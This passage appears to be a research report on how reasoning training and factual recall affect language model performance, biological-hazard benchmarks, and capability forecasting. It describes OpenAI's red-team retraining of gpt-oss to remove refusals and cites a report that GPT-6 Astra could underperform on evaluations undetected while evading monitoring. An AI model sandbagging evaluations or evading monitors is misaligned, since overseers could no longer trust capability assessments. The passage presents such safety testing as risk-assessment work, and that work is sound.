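At middle effort, Flash beat Pro's lowest-effort GPQA score by 14.5 points. On SimpleQA Verified, Flash at its highest effort was still 10.9 points below Pro at its lowest. Extra thinking more than made up for Flash's smaller size on GPQA but did not make up for it on recall. It still raised recall more here than in most of Zhao and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek-AI also attributes Flash's weaker knowledge to its size, and notes that Flash reasons about as well as Pro when it has a larger thinking budget.

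In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which is between V4-Flash and V4-Pro in size. It has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram, a memory component that the model reads only sparsely. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the base model's world knowledge as comparable to V4-Pro's, but the base model scored 42.3% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 55.2% for V4-Pro's base model and 30.1% for V4-Flash's.

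If recall rose linearly with the logarithm of size between the two V4 models, V4.1-Flash would score about 40% if its size excludes Engram and 44% if it includes Engram. Its actual score falls between these predictions, even though DeepSeek reports improving the training data. This evidence comes from only one developer's models, but it agrees with Li's finding that progress since 2023 has done little for recall at a fixed size.

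### More parameters or more training text

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 6 × 10¹⁸ operations are enough to train a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens or a 200-million-parameter model on 5 billion.

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, looked for the best balance between parameters and training text for each kind of task, using programming as a stand-in for reasoning. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and measured the probability each model gave to the right answers on 19 data sets. Models did best on factual questions with more parameters and less text than Llama 3's developers had calculated for general text, and best on programming with fewer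 parameters and more text.

The training text could have caused this difference, because 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. To test this, Roberts and colleagues raised the share of code from 11% to over 80% in one series and the share of factual text from 22% to 85% in another. Increasing either share raised the best model size for the corresponding skill. At equal shares, factual questions still needed more parameters. The best sizes for the two skills matched only when the text contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual material.

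The researchers suggest that code is easier to compress. A model that learns how a loop works can use it in many programs, but knowing when one bridge opened doesn't help it work out when another did. They also found that programming tests covering many less common languages favoured larger models. Rules that a model rarely sees may take up space much as isolated facts do, though the researchers couldn't test this properly.

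These results apply to pre-training, since none of the models had reasoning training. The tests with different mixtures also used only the smallest compute budget, and factual questions favored larger models most strongly at small budgets. Programming also differs from scientific reasoning. A chemistry problem may need both a general method and several uncommon facts, so its best balance could fall between those for factual questions and programming.

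### What small models learn by distillation

Distillation can improve a small model's reasoning without adding many facts. When Li, Liu and colleagues trained two small models on mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1, their GPQA scores rose, but the models learned few, if any, of the scientific facts involved.

The gap between factual recall and reasoning can be much larger in an even smaller student. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with only 1.5 billion parameters, did far better on MATH than on TriviaQA in Ma and Hewitt's tests. Some of its mathematical skill may have come from its original training, but a model that size can clearly do competition mathematics while recalling very little trivia.

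Distillation could in principle teach facts too, because the teacher's text can state them. DeepSeek used a version for its V4 models in which the student writes its own text $y$ and the teacher rates it. Training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{student}}\left[\ln\frac{p_{\text{student}}(y)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}\right],$$

which is large when the student writes things that the teacher considers unlikely. If the student starts to write the wrong melting point, the teacher's probabilities can steer it towards the right one, which a plain mark of "wrong" can't do.

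But a teacher model can only pass on facts it has. DeepSeek-AI first trained a base model further to make specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then used them to teach a single general model. If each specialist started from the same base model as its student, it would have had few extra facts to pass on. Recall scores fit this explanation. On SimpleQA Verified, V4-Flash scored 30.1% as a base model and 34.1% after all its later training, when run at the highest effort. V4-Pro rose from 55.2% to 57.9%. At the lowest effort, both scored below their base models. Developers usually test base models with different prompts, so small differences between base and final scores mean little.

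Training on the output of another developer's model may transfer more facts, including false ones. Bojie Li measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a rare fact wrong. Unrelated models hardly ever did, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B and two other models between 36% and 50% of the time. Li thinks Baidu may have trained it heavily on other models' output, which would explain the shared errors, but he can't check this without knowing what the training data contained.

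### Small models that are better at mathematics than science

Being good at mathematics doesn't guarantee being good at science. In OpenAI's results, o1-mini beat the larger o1-preview on MATH (90.0% to 85.5%) but trailed it on GPQA (60.0% to 73.3%). Missing facts are an obvious explanation, since o1-mini scored only 7.6% on SimpleQA. But OpenAI may also have given it less practice in scientific reasoning than in mathematics.

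By April 2025 most of that gap had closed. At high effort, o4-mini and o3 scored 98.2% and 98.1% on MATH and were only 2 points apart on GPQA. If missing facts caused o1-mini's deficit, small models could evidently overcome that problem. However, o4-mini's SimpleQA score was two and a half times o1-mini's, so it may have stored more science facts, either because it is larger or because its training text was better.

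GPQA may also make small models look closer to large ones than they are in scientific work. Its multiple-choice questions cover facts and methods that specialists share, and many of these probably appear often enough in training text for a small model to learn them. DeepSeek-AI reports that V4-Flash matches V4-Pro on several tests of longer tasks but falls behind on the hardest ones. It also reports that V4.1-Flash keeps up with leading closed models on standard tests of this kind but trails much larger models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and other science tasks that need expert knowledge.

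Missing knowledge is a plausible reason for that gap, but larger models may also be better at carrying out long, difficult tasks like these. Giving V4.1-Flash the relevant reference material would help separate the two explanations. If it then caught up, the main problem would be missing facts, many of which a search tool could supply.

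## What published hazard tests show on fact questions and on problem-solving questions

Developers and outside groups test models for knowledge and skills that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. If reasoning training mainly improves models' ability to draw inferences, it should raise scores on laboratory troubleshooting more than scores on hazardous facts. Published results don't establish this difference. Troubleshooting tests also require a lot of specialist knowledge. In one well-documented OpenAI study of gpt-oss, most of the gains came from stopping the model's refusals and letting it search the web.

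### What the main tests measure

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the closest of these tests to pure recall. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released its 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions cover knowledge that is related to the most dangerous facts or leads up to them, because a public test of those facts would help attackers.

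According to WMDP's developers, a model with a low score on the benchmark probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows in the right order. Better reasoning could therefore make a model more dangerous without changing its score much.

Some of WMDP's cybersecurity questions require reasoning about source code or binary data, not just recall. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) describes a version with 3,668 questions, of which 1,987 are on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Because more than half of the overall score comes from cybersecurity, the separate biology and chemistry scores are better measures of recall than the overall score.

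Li, Pan and colleagues also used WMDP to test a method for removing knowledge from a trained model. The method significantly lowered WMDP scores and mostly preserved MMLU scores, which suggests that developers can remove some hazardous facts without much loss of general knowledge. The result doesn't show that reasoning ability is preserved equally well, because MMLU is mainly a knowledge test.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and it excludes explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of practical virology knowledge. Finding out why an experiment failed takes both inference and knowledge of what usually goes wrong, so the test draws on both recall and reasoning. Of its 279 questions, 172 require images. Experts scored 21.1% on the other 107, which text-only models can attempt.

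In ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench collection of biology research tests, the solver has to troubleshoot a laboratory protocol that contains an error. The prompt includes the protocol, so ProtocolQA probably depends less on recall than the VCT does, but recognising a wrong step still requires knowing what the right one would be.

LAB-Bench also includes SeqQA, a set of sequence questions, and questions about the research literature. SeqQA supplies the data and requires the solver to work through it, so it is the closest to calculation. The literature questions mainly test recall when a model answers closed-book, but with a search tool they test whether it can find and read the right paper.

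*LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, has a version of the sequence test that could help show whether a model has memorised answers or learned the method. Biologists wrote 20 question templates, and a program turned each into 20 variants with different sequences or data. A model that has learned the method should solve most variants of a template, rather than just the one whose answer it memorised.

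### Why gains on these tests are hard to compare

The scoring rule can make troubleshooting appear to improve more than recall. VCT questions can have several correct options. Suppose each question has five options, the solver judges each one independently, and an answer counts only if all five judgements are right. A solver who judges 74% of the options correctly then gets 22% of the questions right. Raising that accuracy to 85% doubles the score to 44%.

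On a test of single true-or-false statements, the same improvement would add only 11 points, whether the solver had remembered more facts or reasoned better about them. Four-option tests like WMDP also have less room for improvement, since guessing alone scores 25%, compared with about 3% on the five-option multi-select test.

Scores from smaller question sets are noisier. For a model that scores around 50%, the standard error is about 1.4 points on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and 5 points on 101 text-only VCT questions. A difference of several points between two models can therefore be meaningful on WMDP's fact questions but could easily be due to chance on VCT's troubleshooting questions.

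Tests with the same or similar names can also differ in format, so a score on one version can't serve as the baseline for a score on another. According to *LABBench2*, ProtocolQA was very difficult as a multiple-choice test when it came out, and developers such as OpenAI then made versions that require a written answer. The new ProtocolQA2 uses longer protocols, and for some questions the model has to find the error in a document such as a PDF.

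Two generations of models also differ in more than reasoning training, so a difference in their scores can't be credited to that training alone. The alternative is to compare one model at different effort settings, but OpenAI's published hazard scores don't usually allow this. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs capability assessments at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound on what a model can do. That is sensible for judging risk, but without a low-effort score, readers can't tell how much the extra reasoning added.

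The better-controlled evidence comes from outside hazard testing. In experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues, extra effort seemed to help more with SeqQA than with other biology questions. But giving small models a list of relevant facts raised their LAB-Bench scores far more than training them in mathematical reasoning did, so missing knowledge may hold small models back on laboratory questions more generally.

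### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b, so testing the released version isn't enough to estimate the risk. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers retrained the model before its release, imitating a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and scores on tests such as GPQA held up.

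The researchers then trained gpt-oss to browse the web while reasoning and gave it biology problems to practise on. The problems included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP was no longer a fair test of the retrained model. Because troubleshooting was the model's weakest area compared with experts, they also had o3 insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

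Scores rose substantially on many biology tests, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing questions and being able to use the browser. The effect of refusals is clearest on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-answer questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the retrained one passed the expert baseline. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't measure how much the model's problem-solving improved.

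The benefit from browsing suggests that missing facts were limiting the model. This fits the search experiment on general questions, where looking things up helped far more than thinking longer. The result doesn't show that reasoning training is unimportant in biology, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and the researchers measured only what a little more training added. They also used the highest effort setting throughout.

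Another form of test-time compute is to sample several answers and take the most common one. On a multiple-choice test called Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, sampling more answers didn't raise the score, so the model was probably repeating the same mistakes, much as GPT-4o seemed to in biology and chemistry on GPQA Diamond.

After all this training, gpt-oss still fell short of experts on ProtocolQA. It did well by comparison on questions about specialist knowledge, which looks like evidence that troubleshooting lags behind recall. The expert scores, however, measure different things:

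| Test | Answer format | Expert score | What the expert score represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80% | The experts' most common answers |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Short written answer | 54% | An expert at the 80th percentile |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Multi-select | 22% | The average expert |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answer | About 20% | An approximate expert baseline |

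The 80% score comes from a vote among experts, which cancels out many individual mistakes, so a typical expert working alone would probably score lower. The ProtocolQA baseline is for a strong expert and the VCT baseline is for an average one, so a model that is equally good at both tests could beat the VCT baseline and fall short of the ProtocolQA one. The 22% figure is for the full VCT, but the researchers tested the models on 101 text-only questions.

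*Beam Model Technical Report* notes that expert scores on a related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, come from subsets of questions matched to each expert, not from the whole test. A model that scores higher than these experts has shown unusual breadth, but it may still know less than each expert does about their own speciality.

A comparison with other open models gives a better hint about the roles of recall and reasoning. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025 without a long-reasoning mode, did about as well on the Tacit Knowledge test as the retrained gpt-oss, even though the retrained model had a browser and had practised on biology questions. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. A large store of facts should help on this test because some answers may require tracking down the author of a paper or knowing people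 in the field.

TroubleshootingBench should depend less on memorized text, because scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols that they had used themselves and that weren't available online, then introduced errors. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss beat the other open models on this test by a statistically significant margin, both before and after retraining. We would expect this result if a smaller reasoning-trained model were better at diagnosing problems and a larger conventional one were better at recalling facts.

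But the models it beat also included DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3 Thinking, which both have reasoning training, so reasoning training alone can't explain the whole lead. The version of the test the models took has only 52 questions, and OpenAI built the test, so independent results on it would be useful.

### Removing biology from the training text

The gpt-oss study also tested the effect of limiting a model's training data. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the gpt-oss pre-training text and cut several biology datasets by about half. It hadn't made the same cut for o4-mini, which does about as well as gpt-oss-120b on general tests such as GPQA and AIME. If the cut had removed important knowledge, o4-mini should have done better than gpt-oss-120b in biology.

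Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training, after which the two models performed similarly on the biology tests. They conclude that reducing the amount of biology text had no substantial effect.

One explanation is that most facts on these tests appear in many documents, so a model still sees them often enough after half the text is removed. Another is that the tests depend more on general reasoning than on specialist facts. The second explanation has some support, since o4-mini scored higher on SimpleQA but had no similar advantage in biology. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows how else the two models differ, and o4-mini could have had weaknesses that cancelled out the benefit of more biology text.

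The researchers also suggest that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge about the world rather than from reasoning. If so, further pre-training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might improve the model in ways that reinforcement learning couldn't. They raise this as something their study may have missed, but they didn't test it. The result with o4-mini doesn't rule it out, because halving some datasets is a much milder change than removing a subject altogether.

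The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1-0528 with browsing. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach the company's High level for biological and chemical risk.

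The other open models didn't get the same retraining as gpt-oss, and they had a browser in only some of the comparisons, so their scores probably understate what an attacker could get from them. This weakens any claim that gpt-oss reasons better about biology, but it strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of the models already available.

### Novices in a laboratory

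Hazard tests matter because high scores might mean that a model can help people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without instruction for eight weeks on tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus.

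The researchers chose models that had done well on tests including ProtocolQA and the VCT. Participants could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 became available during the trial.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any individual task was statistically significant in the full group. Despite AI's high benchmark scores, most novices who used it did not become competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

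However, the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit from AI. Its designers expected completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people finished that the comparison had little statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the control group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6.

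The results also suggested a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it uses more of the data.

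The control group had internet access, so both groups could look up published facts. A model that only recalled those facts would have offered convenience more than new information. To help beyond that, it had to find the relevant facts faster, explain them or work out why something had failed. WMDP scores are a poor guide to that kind of help, and troubleshooting scores should in principle be a better one.

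Even so, a good troubleshooting score does not guarantee useful help. Experts wrote the precise questions in the VCT and LAB-Bench, but a novice may not know which details to mention and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Around 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

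The models also made mistakes on problems that seem to call for reasoning. In the cloning task, participants needed help analysing sequences and choosing materials, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to request the right ones. These results are a reason for caution about sequence tests, where extra reasoning had looked especially promising.

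Because everyone in the AI group had access to reasoning-trained models, the trial can't show whether those models help more than conventional ones. That would require a third group with access only to conventional models. Heavier AI use didn't predict success in cell culture, but participants chose how much to use it, and those who struggled may have asked more questions.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic currently conclude

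OpenAI rates hazardous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the High level in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Test scores are only one part of that decision. Wallace and colleagues say it also depends on threat models and safeguards.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry but still placed o3 below that level. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same High rating in August 2026. In November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol High in biology and chemistry and Critical, a higher level, in cybersecurity, according to the finding quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capabilities.

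Biology scores no longer rise with every new model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (mid-2026) found that the model scored higher than any earlier model on three measures. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological capability. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse on OpenAI's tests for the High level and slightly better on those for the Critical level.

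This could mean that general improvements have stopped helping much in biology, or that the older tests leave little room for improvement. The newest models might also do worse on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected. Because this happened in adversarial tests where experimenters pushed the model to evade monitoring, it is a reason to be cautious about low scores but doesn't show that the biology scores are false.

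SecureBio addressed the simpler problem of refusals by testing the same version of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards, including a variant without biological safeguards. Because the underlying model is the same, comparing the variants can show whether a low score reflects inability or refusal.

Anthropic calls the ability to help with non-novel chemical and biological weapons CB-1, and the ability to help with novel ones CB-2. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. This finding depends partly on Anthropic's earlier assessment of Claude Mythos 5, because it judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than that model.

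Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold but considered this much less clear than for its previous models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For the later Mythos 5.1, it again concluded that the model couldn't replace the very specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon.

That conclusion came from both automated tests and evaluations run by people. An outside review by MCNAIR notes that it depends heavily on the latter, which are slow and hard to repeat for every new model. But automated tests may be a poor substitute, because a question with a known answer can test whether a model recalls or applies existing knowledge, while designing a novel weapon would by definition require something that isn't yet in the literature.

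A cautious rating can differ from a measured effect, as Anthropic's earlier findings on Claude Opus 4 show. According to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025), Anthropic ran tests ranging from knowledge questions and LAB-Bench to trials with people. It applied its ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would give the kind of help that calls for them.

Anthropic has since said that Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 weren't capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. This doesn't contradict the 2025 decision, because that decision was a precaution under uncertainty and the later statement concerns skilled users. Anthropic now considers its newer models capable of far more complex scientific work, so it has tightened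 its rules.

Anthropic has also updated its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, as listed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). A finding that a model is below CB-2 may therefore mean something slightly different before and after that report, even if the test scores are the same.

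## Forecasting hazardous capability when reasoning improves faster than recall

Ratings like High and CB-1 apply to existing models. Anyone planning safeguards also has to estimate what models will be able to do in a year or two, and the simplest way is to extend a trend in test scores. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong when a task requires both facts and inferences and only one is improving quickly.

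### A task with ten steps

Imagine a project with ten steps, each of which requires one fact and one inference. At each step, the model has the fact with probability $k$ and makes the inference correctly with probability $r$. If these chances are all independent and a single failure ruins the project, the model completes it with probability

$$(kr)^{10}.$$

| | r = 0.90 | r = 0.98 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
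| k = 0.90 | 12% | 28% | 35% |
| k = 0.99 (with lookup) | 32% | 74% | 90% |

Better reasoning can more than double the success rate, from 12% to 28%, without the model learning anything new about the field. But if the model has each fact only 90% of the time, even perfect reasoning raises the rate to 35%. If looking facts up raises k to 0.99, the model with r = 0.98 succeeds 74% of the time.

This ceiling makes trends misleading. Suppose r starts at 0.90 and the reasoning error rate halves every year, while k stays at 0.90. Over three years, success rises from 12% to 21%, then 27%, then 31%. A forecaster who extended the first year's gain in a straight line would predict 38% for the third year, which is above the ceiling.

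If the model then gets a search tool that raises k to 0.99, its success rate jumps from 31% to 80%. The same tool would have raised the original model's success rate only from 12% to 32%. Much of the jump therefore comes from three years of reasoning improvements whose effect had been limited by missing facts.

All these figures assume independence, which hides how missing facts are distributed. With r still at 0.98 and the average k at 0.90, a model that knows all ten facts for 90% of projects and none for the rest succeeds 74% of the time, not 28%. If it instead knows nine of the facts 99% of the time each and the last, very obscure one only 9% of the time, it succeeds 7% of the time. An average recall score can't distinguish these cases, so a forecaster needs to know which facts a model is missing and whether the task depends on them.

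The assumption also leaves out any effect of reasoning on recall. Thinking helps a model recall some stored facts, and the model can infer others from related ones. If the change that raises r to 0.98 also raises k from 0.90 to 0.93, success reaches 40%, above the supposed ceiling of 35%.

Real projects also allow some mistakes. If a model detects half of its faulty inferences and retries each once, success at k = 0.90 and r = 0.98 rises from 28% to 31%. The gain is small because most failures now come from missing facts, which retrying an inference doesn't supply.

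Laboratory work adds a third requirement, that someone carry out each step by hand. If a person does each step correctly 90% of the time, the 74% success rate falls to 26%.

### Scaling laws for several skills

Putting numbers into such a calculation requires separate forecasts for different abilities. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from quantities such as its size and training compute. Many predict one score at a time, but two methods from 2024 divide performance into several skills.

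Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a group of models that a developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. Three combinations of these scores explained about 97% of the variation between models. The researchers interpret the three combinations as general ability, reasoning (mainly mathematics and code) and programming.

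Each model $m$ then has a short list of skill levels $S_m$. Within a family $f$, these levels rise with the logarithm of training compute $C_m$, and a weighted sum of them predicts accuracy on some other task:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. The weights $\beta$ show how much each skill matters for the task, and $\theta_f$ shows how efficiently the family turns compute into each skill.

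The method worked well on stronger models than those used to fit it. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of multi-step computer tasks from the results of weaker models alone. They also predicted how much step-by-step prompting would improve larger models' scores on grade-school mathematics. Models with high scores in general knowledge and programming gained most, as one would expect if knowledge and reasoning help each other.

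If reasoning training raises only the reasoning part of $S_m$, the formula predicts large gains on tasks that give reasoning a high weight and small gains elsewhere. However, the first combination of scores alone explained nearly 80% of the variation, so the skills of these models mostly rose together. That makes it hard to use them to predict what happens when one skill improves alone. Ruan and colleagues last checked their forecasts on models available by 1 September 2024, eleven days before OpenAI released o1-preview.

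Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, use a formula that represents a change in training more directly. For family $i$ and skill $k$, a model with $s$ parameters and $t$ training tokens has the skill level

$$\theta_{ik} = \alpha_{ik} + \beta_k^{\top}\,(\log s,\ \log t,\ \log s \log t).$$

The slopes $\beta_k$ are the same for every model family. The starting level $\alpha_{ik}$ is specific to each family and includes the effects of data quality and post-training. The method can estimate this level from a single model, so a forecaster can test one small model and predict how larger models in the same family will perform.

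In this framework, reasoning training would create a new model family with a higher starting level for reasoning. Suppose that level rises by 1.5, and reasoning has a weight of 1 on a physics test and 0.2 on a recall test. A model that scored 50% on both would now score 82% in physics and 57% in recall. Larger models in the new family would keep the advantage but wouldn't improve faster with size and training text than before. If developers keep increasing the amount of reasoning training, each release needs a new starting level, which the formula can't predict. A forecaster would have to add the amount of reasoning training as an input.

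Both methods add skills together, while the ten-step model multiplies them. This is a deeper problem for hazard forecasts because, when skills add, enough reasoning can make up for almost any lack of knowledge. Suppose a forecaster sees success rise from 12% to 28% as r goes from 0.90 to 0.98, and fits a straight line relating the log-odds of success to the log-odds of r. For r = 0.998, the line predicts 63%, but the ten-step formula gives 34% because k hasn't changed. The line and the formula both fit the first two results perfectly, so the forecaster may not be able to tell from past scores which is right until reasoning is nearly perfect.

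Choosing the right models to test would help forecasters. Ruan and colleagues found that forecasts based on 12 carefully selected models were almost as good as those based on all 47 they had used to fit the formula. For a biology test, a useful selection would include small reasoning-trained models, which reason well but know few facts, and large conventional models, which know many facts but reason less well. A forecaster could then see whether high reasoning ability makes up for poor recall on that test.

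### A one-time rise or a faster trend

Forecasts for the next few years also depend on whether reasoning training raised scores once or made them rise faster from then on. The Epoch Capabilities Index is useful here because it combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to 8 April 2024, with a 90% confidence interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The best score rose by about 8.3 points a year before the acceleration and 15.5 points a year afterwards. OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September 2024, after the interval ends, so reasoning training may not be the whole cause.

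The estimated break date of April 2024 is less informative than it seems, because Epoch AI required the lines before and after the break to meet. If scores jumped suddenly in September 2024, two connected lines could only fit the jump by bending earlier. To estimate how much earlier, we can use the unconnected lines that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning and non-reasoning models with data up to September 2026. These rise by 14 and 6 points a year, respectively. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line is already about 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, it meets the other line in about February 2024. Requiring the lines to meet would therefore give a date of roughly April 2024 even if nothing had changed until September.

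The scores of conventional models are better evidence of another cause. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Progress had therefore sped up even among models without reasoning training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 130 in June 2024, before anyone could have trained on o1's answers.

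Some of the later conventional models may have benefited indirectly from reasoning training. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an early version of R1. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, so the first year may not have been as flat as it looks. Even so, better data or other training methods probably contributed to the acceleration.

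Whatever started it, the acceleration was more than a one-time jump. If scores had jumped by 4.7 points and then gone back to rising by 6 points a year, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 148, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a stricter test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and compared how well they predicted later ones. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply, though several other accelerating curves fitted each measure nearly as well.

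The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It is a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have trained models for such restricted conditions, but there was only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could have missed a change. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers easily. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

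Hazardous biological capability has therefore not necessarily accelerated by the same amount. Epoch AI classifies every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the steeper trend includes gains from larger models and better training text. A one-point gain on the index also has no fixed practical meaning. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100.

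Whether reasoning keeps improving matters more when the model can look up facts. On the ten-step task, once reasoning has reached r = 0.98, closed-book success stays at 28% if reasoning stops improving and rises only to 35% if it becomes perfect. With lookup, the corresponding figures are 74% and 90%. Misjudging the reasoning trend would therefore put a forecast of closed-book performance off by at most 7 points, while overlooking a new search tool would cause a much larger error.

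### Why a score needs an inference budget

Inference means running a trained model, so an inference budget is the test-time compute a user is willing to pay for. A score reported without an inference budget describes only one way of using the model. In DeepSeek's 2026 tests, for example, V4-Flash scored about 17 points higher on GPQA Diamond at its highest effort setting than at its lowest.

OpenAI's Pro models give a rougher idea of what a large budget adds on a broad range of tests. These are the scores in Epoch AI's index for three pairs that OpenAI released in late 2025 and 2026:

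| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

At 14 points a year, these differences equal about 6 to 11 weeks of progress. These estimates are rough because OpenAI may have changed more than the amount of compute, and the confidence intervals within each pair overlap. An average over many benchmarks can also hide much larger gains on a few of them.

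Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, explains why this matters for misuse. Someone with only a few questions can spend a thousand times the usual amount on each, which a company serving millions of people can't do for every question. More models, including those whose weights anyone can download, could therefore reach a dangerous level on a small number of tasks.

Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards once a model scores 50% on some test. The developer measures 44% with 10,000 tokens per question, and each tenfold increase in tokens adds 5 points, so the model would score 54% with a million tokens per question. At $10 per million tokens, running ten questions at that level would cost $100. The developer's score is accurate, but it's a poor guide to what a determined user could achieve.

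Rules based on training compute have a related weakness, because a model can also perform better by using more compute to answer. The EU's AI Act presumes greater risk for models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and California's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much compute to answer.

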